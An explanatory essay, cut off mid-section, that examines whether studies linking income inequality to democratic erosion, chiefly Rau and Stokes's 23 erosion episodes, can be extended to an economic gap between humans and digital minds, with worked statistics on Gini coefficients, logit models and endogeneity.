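# Can research on inequality and democracy tell us about inequality between humans and digital minds?

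## From human inequality to a gap between humans and digital minds

Economic inequality is the uneven division of income or wealth among the members of a society. Political scientists have studied for decades whether it endangers democracy, and in all of this research both the rich and the poor are human. Researchers have mostly compared countries to see whether democracies with a wide gap between rich and poor suffer more coups, or more often elect leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes recently found that more unequal democracies were more likely to erode.

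That may not always be so. A digital mind is a possible computer-based being with interests of its own, such as a conscious AI system or a simulated human brain. Philosophers disagree about whether any exist and what it would take for one to exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) assumes that an AI system with a suitable architecture could be conscious. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that a system could count as a person without feeling anything, if it had a sense of justice and could form and pursue its own idea of a good life. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) sets the dispute aside and counts any AI system that shows enough of certain outward traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn.

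If digital minds came to own property or to vote, society would have a new economic gap between humans as a group and digital minds as a group. This is the human-digital gap, whichever group is richer. It could be far wider than any gap between human classes, and existing research on inequality is a natural place to look for its likely effects on a democracy.

### The inference

Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

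1. Economic inequality raises the risk that a democracy fails.
2. Including digital minds would create a very large human-digital gap.
3. The relationship between inequality and democratic failure that holds among humans also holds for that gap.
4. Therefore, a democracy that included digital minds would be at risk.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but only premise 1 has observational support. Premise 2 rests on economic theory and on guesses about law and technology. Nobody can observe whether premise 3 is true, because no society with digital minds exists yet.

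### What the research on countries measures

Most studies measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, a number between 0 (everyone has the same amount) and 1 (one person has everything), which many publications multiply by 100. For example, if five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 thousand dollars a year, their mean income is 40 thousand. If we draw two of them at random, allowing the same person to come up twice, their incomes differ by an average of 32 thousand over the 25 possible draws. The Gini coefficient is this average difference divided by twice the mean, which is 32/80, or 0.40. If the richest person earned the whole 200 thousand, the coefficient would be 0.80, the maximum for a group of five. The maximum approaches 1 only as the group grows.

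The Gini coefficient depends on what one counts. For the United States, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite a coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The coefficient measures only how the total is shared, so it would still be 0.40 if all five people became ten times richer.

Researchers usually study how inequality relates to the fate of democracies by running a regression. They assemble a table in which each row is typically a country-year (one country in one year) and fit an equation that links the outcome to characteristics of the country, such as its Gini coefficient, its average income and the age of its democracy. The equation estimates how much more likely the outcome is where inequality is higher and the other listed characteristics are the same. The estimate comes from comparing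 countries that differ in many ways, including some the table leaves out, and not from an experiment that raised inequality in one country but not in an otherwise identical one.

In premise 1, "fails" could mean either democratic breakdown or democratic erosion. Breakdown is the end of a democracy, for example by a coup, as in Chile in 1973. Erosion is the gradual weakening of checks on government by elected leaders, as in Hungary after 2010. Breakdowns can usually be dated, but researchers who study erosion have to decide how much weakening counts and when it began. The causes may also differ, since soldiers may seize power for different reasons than voters re-elect a leader with little respect for the courts. Evidence that inequality is associated with erosion is therefore not evidence that it is associated with breakdown, and anyone who worries about digital minds should say which of the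 two they fear.

Premise 1 is also a causal claim. A regression can show that unequal democracies erode more often, which would be enough to identify the countries at risk, but the inference requires inequality to cause some of the erosion. This is hard to establish because there are few episodes of erosion (Rau and Stokes had 23), so a few countries can drive the result. Democracy also affects inequality, because elected governments tax, spend and regulate. This is an example of endogeneity, in which the outcome, or something else that influences the outcome, affects the supposed cause.

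### Three gaps

Premise 2 speaks of a very large gap, but writers on AI and inequality have at least three different gaps in mind.

Most of the published work concerns inequality among humans. Growiec and colleagues explain the usual argument. Everyone has one brain, so the capacity to work is spread fairly evenly, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their heirs. If AI systems came to perform every essential task, the share of income that goes to human labour would fall towards zero, and the distribution of income would come to follow the distribution of capital. In the United States the Gini coefficient for ownership of public stock already exceeds 0.9. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites similar earlier results, including work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo on how automation enriches the owners of capital. *Agentic Inequality* (2025)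 adds disparities in people's access to AI agents and in the number and quality of the agents they have. In this literature AI is something that people own or use. Applying the research on democracy to such extreme inequality would require extrapolating a long way, but the inequality would still be among human citizens.

The outcome is different if digital minds own resources themselves. In one scenario in the survey by Growiec and colleagues, humans and autonomous AI systems accumulate capital side by side in a "dual" economy. The fraction of physical capital that belongs to AI, ζ_K, lies between 0 and 1 as long as the AI systems respect human property rights, and it approaches 1 as the AI economy outgrows the human one. The growth then goes almost entirely to AI. Yet inequality among humans may decline again after an initial rise, because humans are left with a relatively stagnant economy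 of their own.

This result depends on who is included in the calculation. Growiec and colleagues compute inequality among humans only, and treat capital owned by an autonomous AI like capital owned by foreigners, so its income leaves the country. The Gini coefficient that political scientists use could therefore fall while the human-digital gap widened towards its limit. Premise 1 on its own would then suggest that democracy was getting safer. Reaching the opposite conclusion requires including digital minds in the calculation, which raises the main difficulty with premise 2, how to count beings that can copy themselves.

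In *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the economist Anton Korinek (2018) set out a framework that treats humans and machines symmetrically, as intelligent entities, and asked what determines the distribution of resources between them. Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes his bleak scenario, in which superintelligent entities (machines or enhanced humans) command so much of what is scarce that ordinary people fall below subsistence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a less alarming view in response to the worry that corporations run by AI systems could lead to an "AI oligarchy". It argues that without such corporations, the returns from automation would probably go to a few technology companies, and that humans would keep the vote and could tax and regulate. This argument assumes that democracy would survive the gap between humans and digital minds,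 which is still in question.

Finally, digital minds might produce a lot of wealth and own none of it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an AI system called Emma, with a cognitive makeup like an ordinary adult's. Emma is subject to laws and economic rules like everyone else, but she cannot vote, own property or enter into contracts on her own. Her maker does not let her develop or express political views, for fear of annoying its customers. This would be the default under current law, which generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, describe how such a class could grow even with its members' consent. An unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet demand until the copies form an "exploited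 underclass".

A propertyless class of this kind is easy to mistake for ordinary inequality among humans because the same economy can fit both descriptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world in which AI labour fully replaces human labour and people receive AI labour according to their wealth. A parameter, λ, sets how strongly wealth counts. At λ = 0 every person gets the same amount, and as λ rises, more goes to people who were already rich. If the AI workers have no interests, the model describes only inequality among humans. But if they are digital minds, it also describes a working population that has nothing at any value of λ, even when all humans receive equal shares.

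There seems to be no published estimate of how much digital minds would own relative to humans, although the literature is young and scattered, so one may exist. Growiec and colleagues derive a direction of change, but no dates or amounts. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval spanning several orders of magnitude. These estimates don't measure what digital minds would own, which could be everything or nothing. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts to forecast the capacity of digital minds for welfare, the claims they would make on their own behalf and the political attention they would attract, none of which is a forecast of property. So "very large" in premise 2 is not based on any measurement.

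### The 99.99 to 0.01 split

The most definite figures available come from a proposal about how resources might be shared. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) humans receive 100% of resources;
- (B) "super-beneficiaries" receive 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

A super-beneficiary is a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom expect that many digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, for reasons that range from the mundane to the speculative. Software is quick to copy, computer hardware may become much cheaper than food and housing, and a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, or enjoy pleasures that no human brain can produce. They imagine a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times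 as much life.

The argument for policy (C) is that each side gives up very little. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would prefer (B) but should find (C) about 99.99% as good. From an ordinary human point of view, (A) is best, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that (C) may be more than 90% as desirable, because digital minds would allow an economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Policy (C) is a hedge for anyone unsure which moral view is right, and it gives both sides less reason to fight for everything.

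The claim that humans could live well on 0.01% of total resources depends on how much the total grows. With that share, humanity would have as much in total as it has today only after ten-thousandfold growth. After millionfold growth it would have a hundred times as much, but even thousandfold growth would leave it with only a tenth. The Gini coefficient does not reflect these differences, because it does not depend on the size of the total.

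The 99.99% figure is useful as a worked example because it is precise and extreme, but it is not a forecast or even a fixed recommendation. Bostrom and Shulman repeat the comparison, but they also suggest that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%. The digital side would then have nine times as much as the human side, rather than 9,999 times as much as under (C). They think the case for the 10% is weaker than the case for a more modest guarantee of one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person, which totals 0.0008% for eight billion people.

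Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making such a bargain last. If digital minds formed an enormous majority and each had a vote, democratic principles would entitle them to control taxes, transfers and the property system. An equal basic income for every mind, human or digital, could fall below what a human body needs. It would help to have evidence on whether a democracy can survive such a divide.

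### Extrapolation

Applying that evidence from existing democracies to a gap between humans and digital minds requires extrapolation, i.e. applying a finding to values, populations or conditions outside those in which researchers observed it. Suppose a regression uses data from countries with Gini coefficients between 0.25 and 0.60. The fitted equation will give a prediction for a coefficient of 0.95, but no country in the data had a coefficient that high, and another equation that fits the data just as well may give a very different prediction.

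This difficulty would arise with any sufficiently unequal society, even an entirely human one. Premise 3 also requires that the parties be alike in the relevant respects, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall that, in describing the conditions under which people need rules of justice, the political philosopher John Rawls assumed that individuals have roughly similar powers, so that none can dominate the rest. A being that can split into copies, merge them again and persist indefinitely may not meet this condition. It also undermines the principle of one person, one vote, which assumes that persons are easy to count. On the other hand, Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility that humans could design digital minds from the start to support the protection of human property, which no ruling class has ever been able to do with the poor.

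Such differences may make the gap between humans and digital minds more or less dangerous than its size suggests. We cannot find out which from regressions on country-year data, because every person in the data is human. The evidence has to come from political models of conflict over wealth, if their assumptions fit digital minds, and from cases in which very different parties have shared a legal system, such as citizens and corporations, or Māori and settlers in colonial New Zealand.

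## A study of 23 episodes of democratic erosion

*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) provides the strongest recent evidence for premise 1, that economic inequality raises the risk that a democracy fails. Rau and Stokes found that inequality predicted erosion more reliably than national wealth did, and that the association held in more than 100 statistical models. All of the models use the same 23 episodes of erosion, which limits what anyone can conclude from them, even about humans.

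### How Rau and Stokes identified erosion

The main analysis covers 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020. In that time, democracy eroded in 22 of the countries in the data, and it did so twice in one of them, the Philippines. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, a later article by Rau and Stokes for the American Federation of Teachers, lists all 22 countries, including Hungary, Poland, Turkey, Bolivia, Botswana, India and the United States.

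Rau and Stokes used a rule from the political scientist Melis Laebens to decide which countries were eroding and when. The rule draws on ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks experts to score countries on many questions. Five of the ratings cover how well courts and legislatures constrain the government, such as whether it obeys the high court and whether it purges judges. Another seven cover how well voters and civil society can constrain it, and include ratings of press censorship and the independence of the election authority. A country counts as eroding if at least one rating in each group has fallen significantly in the last five years and the country was not autocratic when the incumbent first won office.

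"Significantly" here means at the 68% credibility level. This is looser than the 95% researchers more often use, and with twelve ratings per country, some will meet it by chance. Laebens then examined every candidate and removed those in which the decline did not come from a power grab by the incumbent. Most of the cases removed involved political instability after corruption scandals. The list of 23 therefore depends on the opinions of V-Dem's experts and on Laebens's judgment about individual countries.

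Rau and Stokes left out democracies that fell to coups, and they describe the earlier evidence on inequality and coups as mixed. If coups were more common in unequal democracies, this exclusion would remove unequal democracies that had not eroded and make the association between inequality and erosion look stronger than it was.

### The equation

Each country-year in the data is coded 1 if the country was eroding and 0 if it was not. A straight line fitted to these values could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Rau and Stokes avoid this with a logit model, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

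Their simplest model has 1,922 country-years and only one explanatory variable, the Gini coefficient of income after taxes and transfers, on the scale from 0 to 100:

log-odds of erosion = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

Sweden had a Gini coefficient of 26.4 in 2017. Its log-odds are −4.934 + 0.067 × 26.4, or about −3.17. The odds are e^−3.17, or 0.042, which gives a probability of about 4%. For the United States, at 38.4, Rau and Stokes report 8.4% (the rounded coefficients above give 8.6%). South Africa was the most unequal democracy in the data, with a predicted risk of 31%, which the equation gives for a Gini coefficient of about 62.

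Each additional point on the Gini scale multiplies the odds of erosion by e^0.067, or about 1.07, so ten points nearly double them. The coefficient's standard error is 0.017, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.034 to 0.100. Even if the model is right, a ten-point increase could therefore multiply the odds by anywhere from 1.4 to 2.7.

The 8.4% for the United States is the probability that a country with that Gini coefficient is eroding in a given year, not the probability that it starts to erode. An average spell of erosion lasts nine years, so most erosion years in the data belong to a spell that had already begun. Roughly 170 of the 1,922 country-years, or about 9%, are erosion years. Erosion began 23 times, compared with about 1,750 country-years without erosion, so the chance that a healthy democracy started to erode in a given year was about 1.3%.

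Rau and Stokes also report that a model with three variables (the Gini coefficient, GDP per capita and the calendar year) predicts erosion correctly "80% of the time". This figure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country-year with erosion than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would score 50%.

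An AUC of 80% measures how well the model ranks pairs of country-years by risk, not the share of countries it classifies correctly. A forecaster who always said "no erosion" would be right in 91% of the country-years but would have an AUC of only 50%. The 80% also reflects more than inequality. In the same model, the odds of erosion rise by about 20% with each calendar year, so the model can rank many pairs correctly just because one country-year is from 2018 and the other from 1998. Rau and Stokes also describe draws from the dataset they used to fit the model, which is an easier test than predicting erosion in new countries or later years.

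### 1,922 rows and 23 events

The regression has 1,922 observations, but they are not independent. For example, the conservative party PiS governed Poland for eight years from 2015. Poland's observation for 2018 therefore describes the same government as its observation for 2017, with much the same level of inequality, and adds little information about why Poland's democracy eroded.

Pasting ten copies of every row into the table would shrink conventional standard errors by a factor of about three. The formula would count the copies as new evidence, even though they add no information. Consecutive years from the same country can be close to copies. In the income data in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy* (Ansell and Samuels 2018), the standard deviation of the Gini coefficient was 6.6 points between countries and only 2.3 points within a country over time.

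A standard approximation for the effective number of observations is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per country and ρ is the correlation between rows from the same country. Here n is 1,922 and m is about 21. If ρ were 0.5, the data would hold about as much information as 175 independent observations, and if ρ were 0.9, about 100. These values of ρ are only illustrations, but any plausible one brings the total much closer to the number of countries than to the number of rows.

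The rarity of erosion further limits what we can learn from the data. Thousands of uneventful years in stable democracies would add little information about what distinguishes the 23 episodes. A rule of thumb in medical statistics, which many statisticians dispute, is to have at least ten events per explanatory variable. By that standard, 23 events would support two variables, and Rau and Stokes's fuller models have considerably more.

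Rau and Stokes use clustered standard errors because the rows are related. This method allows the errors within each country to be correlated in any way, so a long spell in one country is not counted as many separate confirmations. The standard error of 0.017 includes this correction, but their graph of the curve does not, so the confidence band around the predicted risks is probably too narrow.

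Clustering changes the estimate of uncertainty but leaves the coefficient at 0.067, so if some omitted characteristic of countries causes both inequality and erosion, the coefficient is as misleading as before. The method is also less reliable when few of the blocks contain the event, and here only 22 do. It also assumes that countries are independent of one another, but Rau and Stokes argue that erosion is contagious. Hugo Chávez had the Venezuelan constitution rewritten in 1999, and Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Evo Morales in Bolivia later followed his example. If Rau and Stokes are right, these three episodes are partly one event, and the effective number of episodes is below 23.

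To check whether a single country drives the result, Rau and Stokes reran their main analyses, leaving out one case of erosion at a time. The Gini coefficient remained significant every time. This is reassuring, but a group of related cases could still produce the association together. Seven of the 22 countries are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and five are in sub-Saharan Africa. Rau and Stokes partly address this with models that allow each region its own baseline risk, and they report similar results.

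They also tried reclassifying India, the Philippines and Senegal as never having eroded, in line with an earlier list by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman. Other tests kept only the years with national elections, 68 of which took place during erosion, or used a version of the logit model designed for rare events. The association held in all of these tests, which makes it unlikely that it depends on one arbitrary choice. But the more than 100 models all draw on the same history, so if the 23 episodes happened to fall in unequal countries for some unrelated reason, nearly all of the models would show the same false association.

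### The top of the Gini range

Someone interested in digital minds will look first at the most unequal democracies, because their inequality comes closest to the size of a human-digital gap, but this is also where the data include the fewest countries. The median Gini coefficient is 34, and the United States, at 38.4, is more unequal than 60% of democracies. The remaining countries, about 37 of the 92, have Ginis between 38.4 and about 62.

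Even those 37 are unlikely to be spread evenly. Three quarters of the income Gini coefficients in Ansell and Samuels's data are below 46.2, though their data include dictatorships and use a different source. At the very top, with a Gini coefficient near 62, Rau and Stokes name only South Africa. Its predicted risk of 31% therefore comes from the fitted curve, not from a frequency observed among many countries with similar Gini coefficients.

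South Africa's democracy did erode under President Jacob Zuma, which fits the pattern. The result holds even when Rau and Stokes exclude South Africa, so less unequal countries largely determine the slope of the curve. This makes the slope more robust, but it also means the estimate for extreme inequality depends heavily on what happened at moderate levels.

### A study that found no effect

Ansell and Samuels asked a similar question six years earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. They used data on more than 100 countries since 1960 and three ratings of democracy: Polity (which runs from −10 to 10), Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties, and V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. They tested whether inequality in income, wealth or land predicted a lower rating five years later. In their main models, which compare each country with itself over time, none of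 the three kinds of inequality had a statistically significant effect.

As an explanation, Ansell and Samuels argue that the rich have little reason to attack democracy even when inequality is high, contrary to the usual view that they will undermine it because the poor majority could vote to tax them. Democracy protects property against arbitrary rulers, they say, and wealthy elites often helped to design its institutions. The rich can also defend their income with lobbyists and tax lawyers, which costs little compared with their wealth.

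This is a good objection to one mechanism, but Rau and Stokes mostly have another in mind. In their account, voters who feel left behind lose confidence in courts and legislatures and elect leaders who attack those institutions. Such a leader may also redistribute income, as Morales and Correa did. Democracy could erode this way even if the rich were entirely content with it.

The null result is also less precise than the paper's title suggests. In the first model for Polity, with 1,935 country-years from 97 countries, the coefficient for income inequality is −0.022 (standard error 0.017). The 95% confidence interval for a ten-point increase in the Gini coefficient runs from a fall of about 0.55 in the Polity score to a rise of about 0.11. The sample includes only countries with scores between 6 and 10, so a fall of 0.55 would be more than a tenth of the available range. The data are compatible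 with either no effect or a moderate one.

There are a few exceptions. Among richer countries, higher income inequality was associated with significantly lower Polity scores in two of the models. When Ansell and Samuels measured inequality ten years earlier instead of five, higher income inequality was associated with a lower V-Dem score, but higher wealth inequality was associated with a higher one. They ran many tests, so some of these results may be due to chance.

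The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Ansell and Samuels tried to explain small movements up or down in a score, while Rau and Stokes tried to explain a yes-or-no outcome that requires an incumbent to have grabbed power. The studies also cover different periods. More than a third of Rau and Stokes's erosion years fall after 2015, and Ansell and Samuels, who dated their draft August 2018, could have included few of them. Inequality may have mattered little during the Cold War and more in an age of elected strongmen.

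The two teams use South Africa as evidence for opposite claims. Ansell and Samuels mention it as a very unequal country that Freedom House has consistently rated "free". Rau and Stokes describe it as the most unequal democracy in the data and one that eroded. Both descriptions can be true, since a country may lose some checks on its government and remain above Freedom House's threshold.

The question remains unsettled. In a more recent blog post, *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, Tibor Rutar objects that Rau and Stokes's main models contain almost no control variables and show only a correlation. He ran his own regressions using the income shares of the top 1% and top 0.1% and the wealth share of the top 1%. Countries with higher income inequality had weaker democracies, but when he followed countries over time, the results were mixed and the effects tiny. Rutar also cites a 2025 working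 paper that found no net effect.

His post has not been peer reviewed, and it omits a relevant check. Rau and Stokes report in their appendix that the association persists with country fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries. Nobody seems to have published a re-analysis of Rau and Stokes's own table yet, even though they put their data and code online.

### The dispute over expert ratings

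All of these studies depend on ratings of democracy, most of which involve judgment. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argue that this reliance on judgment may have created a false impression of worldwide decline. They collected indicators that require little judgment, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. Ruling parties have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached their term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. More journalists went to jail, but since about 2008 fewer were murdered.

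V-Dem usually has five to ten experts for each question. Little and Meng report that the experts' answers typically have a standard deviation of 20 to 25% of the scale. V-Dem uses a statistical model to adjust for experts who are harsher or more lenient than others, but the model assumes that each expert's standards stay the same. If years of news about threatened democracies made all experts harsher at once, the adjustment would not correct for it, and scores would fall even though the countries had not changed.

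The people who produce the ratings disagreed. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom help run V-Dem, treated the dispute as part of the long-standing problem of how to cover everything democracy means without introducing bias. Gorokhovskaia replied for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024). Little and Meng had suggested that coders based in the United States might project worries about their own country onto others, and she objected that this did not fit most of Freedom House's analysts.

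In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues proposed a more direct test that uses observable facts about countries to predict the experts' scores. If the experts had become harsher while the facts stayed the same, their scores should have dropped below the predicted level.

The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) warns that indicators that are easy to count may miss aspects of erosion that are hard to measure. Most of Little and Meng's indicators concern elections, but Laebens's definition also requires a decline in the power of courts or legislatures, and a government can pack a court without changing any number in an election database. Little and Meng acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a decline. In a rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they write that all sides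 agree some countries are backsliding.

Rau and Stokes's result concerns whether erosion is more likely in unequal countries, which is a narrower question than whether democracy is declining worldwide. If experts everywhere became harsher at the same rate, the data would contain too many recent cases of erosion, but the extra cases would not be concentrated in unequal countries. Including the calendar year in the model would absorb much of this shift, and the association with inequality is about as strong with it (a coefficient of 0.071) as without it. Random rating errors would tend to hide an association rather than create one.

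More troublingly, experts may be quicker to see erosion in countries they know to be unequal. Little and Meng's evidence concerns changes over time, so it neither supports this possibility nor rules it out. Rau and Stokes defend their data by pointing out that Little and Meng themselves consider V-Dem the best of the expert-coded sources, and that Haggard and Kaufman's list of cases overlaps heavily with their own. That answers the worry about careless coding, but a prejudice shared by many experts would also produce similar lists.

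### More country-years would not help

Political scientists could resolve many of these doubts with time. Another 23 independent episodes of erosion would cut the standard error of the coefficient on the Gini index by about 30%. Better ratings would settle some disputed cases, and longer records would show whether the association was limited to one period.

None of this would reduce the uncertainty about digital minds. Suppose we add a variable D to Rau and Stokes's equation, equal to 1 if digital minds own property or vote in a country and 0 if they do not:

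log-odds of erosion = a + b × Gini + c × D + d × (D × Gini)

The coefficient c is the change in risk from including digital minds at all, and d is the change in how strongly inequality matters once they are included. Premise 3 amounts to assuming that c and d are both zero, with the Gini coefficient calculated over humans and digital minds together.

D is 0 in all 1,922 rows, so the last two terms disappear whatever the values of c and d. The equation fits the data equally well whether digital minds make inequality harmless, make it ten times as dangerous, or make no difference. A statistical program could not estimate the two coefficients, even with a million more rows from human democracies, because D would be 0 in all of them.

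The first democracy to include digital minds would add the first row with a 1. After twenty years, it would have added twenty such rows, all from the same country.

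## When democracy itself shapes inequality

Rau and Stokes's equation takes a country's Gini coefficient as given and estimates the risk to its democracy. But the Gini coefficient depends partly on who governs and how, so the association between inequality and democratic erosion may differ from the effect of changing inequality alone.

### Bolivia and Ecuador

Evo Morales governed Bolivia from 2006 to 2019, and Rafael Correa governed Ecuador from 2007 to 2017. Rau and Stokes count both among the leaders who eroded democracy and note that incomes became more equal under both. In a 2016 referendum, Bolivians voted to keep the limit of two presidential terms. Morales overturned the result through the Constitutional Court and ran for a fourth term in 2019, according to the website Democratic Erosion (2026). He went into exile that year after allegations of electoral fraud and pressure from the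 military. Correa's government increasingly repressed social movements, according to the magazine New Politics.

There is good evidence that governments like these changed the distribution of income. In *The Pink Tide and Income Inequality in Latin America*, Feierherd, Larroulet and colleagues compared 17 countries before and after left-wing presidents took office. The region's average Gini coefficient fell from 0.51 in the early 2000s to 0.47 around 2012, and it fell by an additional 0.024 under left-wing governments. These governments were more likely to raise the minimum wage, pay more generous pensions to the poor and collect more tax. The comparison assumes that inequality would otherwise have followed the same trend in countries that elected left-wing presidents and those that did not, as it had before the left came to power.

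A boom in commodity prices could reduce poverty and also make a president popular enough to defy the courts, even if neither caused the other. Bolivia exports natural gas and Ecuador exports oil, and New Politics connects the later setbacks in both countries with the end of the commodity boom. Feierherd and colleagues adjusted for export prices and volumes and still found a difference. But their estimate covers left-wing governments in general, including Chile's, under which democracy did not erode. It is therefore evidence that elected governments can make incomes more equal, but it doesn't show that attacking the courts has that effect.

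Redistribution by leaders like Morales makes the association between inequality and erosion look weaker than it is. In an invented example, a country has a Gini coefficient of 50 when erosion begins, and the new president lowers it by one point a year, to 42 in the ninth year. If inequality helped bring the president to power, the relevant figure is 50, but the regression uses nine yearly figures that average 46.

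### Inequality after democratization

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, studied the influence of democracy on inequality in a much larger sample. The usual theory, which goes back to a 1981 model by Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, predicts that democracy makes incomes more equal. In the model, the government taxes all incomes at one rate and pays everyone the same amount from the proceeds. Consider again five people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 thousand dollars, with a mean of 40 thousand. If only the richest three can vote, the middle voter earns 40 thousand. A 10% tax would cost this voter 4 thousand and return 4 thousand, so there is no reason to support it. If all five can vote, the middle voter earns 30 thousand, pays 3 thousand and receives 4 thousand. (The example ignores any harm that taxes do to the economy.)

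To test the prediction, Acemoglu and colleagues classified 184 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960, or from independence if that came later, to 2010. Data on taxes and inequality were available for only some of them. The main analysis uses one observation every five years and, in simplified form, this equation:

outcome = ρ × (outcome five years earlier) + γ × (democracy five years earlier) + country effect + period effect + error

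The country effect, or fixed effect, accounts for everything about a country that stays the same, so the equation compares each country with itself before and after a transition. The coefficient ρ measures how much of the outcome persists. Inequality tended to rise temporarily before countries democratized, and a method that ignored this persistence could mistake the return to normal for an effect of democracy.

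Part of each period's change carries over to the next, so the long-run effect of lasting democracy is γ/(1 − ρ). In one version for tax revenue as a share of GDP, γ is 11.7% and ρ is 0.27, which gives 11.7/0.73, or about 16%. This increase is proportional, so a country that collected 16% of its GDP in tax would eventually collect about 18.6%.

The equation is hard to estimate because the country effects distort ρ when each country has only a few observations. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer to use the generalized method of moments (GMM), which removes the country effects by looking at changes between periods, then uses older values of the variables to predict those changes. With this method, they estimate that the Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers fell by 2.01 points following democratization (standard error 1.59), or 3.1 points in the long run. The 95% confidence interval for the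 first figure runs from a fall of about 5.1 points to a rise of about 1.1. They conclude that democracy has no robust effect on inequality, although a moderate reduction would also fit the data.

They offer several reasons taxes might rise without inequality falling. Elites who lose formal power can spend more on lobbying or keep control of the local police, and the middle class may direct public money to itself. Democracy can also open new opportunities that some people are better placed to use than others. Under apartheid, South African law restricted where Black people could live and which jobs they could take, which held down their wages. Inequality rose around the 1994 transition to democracy, probably in part because incomes among Black South Africans grew further apart.

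An average effect near zero may also hide changes in opposite directions. Paul Maarek and a co-author found that inequality rose in egalitarian autocracies after they democratized and fell in very unequal ones. In a later replication, researchers dispute part of their method.

None of these results directly measures what happens to inequality as democracy erodes. A transition from dictatorship is larger and more sudden than the gradual weakening of courts, and it goes in the opposite direction. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that they are not estimating causal effects, because other changes that coincide with democratization could bias their results. Still, the estimates give some idea of scale. South Africa's Gini coefficient is about 36 points higher than Sweden's, far more than the 3 points they associate with a lasting transition. Most of that difference must have other causes. These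 may include old institutions such as land law, which the country effects remove from the comparison.

### Reverse causation, common causes and causal paths

Endogeneity can take several forms, which call for different remedies. In reverse causation, democratic erosion changes inequality, as when a president weakens the legislature and then redistributes income. A common cause affects both erosion and inequality. For example, courts that have been weak since colonial times might let landowners keep disputed estates and also make it easier for a president to ignore judges.

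Researchers can also hide an effect by controlling for a factor that lies on the causal path. Acemoglu and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, which controlled for education when testing whether democracy affects top incomes. If democracy reduces inequality by expanding education, comparing countries with the same level of education removes that effect.

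For a common cause, a standard formula gives the size of the error in a linear regression:

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted factor × its association with inequality)

The "association" is the average difference in the omitted factor for each additional Gini point. Take political polarization, the hostility between supporters of different parties, and suppose that it runs from 0 to 10. All the numbers in this example are invented:

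- With polarization held constant, each Gini point adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of erosion.
- Each point of polarization adds 2 percentage points.
- Polarization is 0.15 points higher for each additional Gini point.

A regression that omits polarization will then estimate the effect of a Gini point as 0.2 + (2 × 0.15) = 0.5 percentage points. Whether the extra 0.3 is an error depends on where polarization comes from. If polarization is a separate cause that happens to be stronger in unequal countries because of their media or party systems, the true effect of inequality is 0.2, and lowering the Gini coefficient by ten points would cut the risk by 2 percentage points. But if inequality itself makes people more polarized, the 0.3 is part of its effect, and the same reduction would cut the risk by 5 points. In both cases, the estimate is 0.5 without polarization in the regression and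 0.2 with it, so we can't use these estimates to distinguish the two cases.

An omitted factor can also hide a real effect. Ansell and Samuels argue that wealthy elites often have reason to protect democracy. Suppose each unit of elite influence lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and each additional Gini point comes with 0.1 more units of elite influence. In a study that omitted elite influence, a true effect of 0.2 percentage points per Gini point would then appear as 0.2 − (2 × 0.1), or zero.

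Rau and Stokes use a logit model, for which the formula is only a rough guide. Omitting a factor from such a model can change the coefficient even if the factor has no association with inequality.

### Rau and Stokes's defence

In *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, Tibor Rutar complains that Rau and Stokes never use the word "endogeneity", but they do address the problem, with several arguments about different parts of it.

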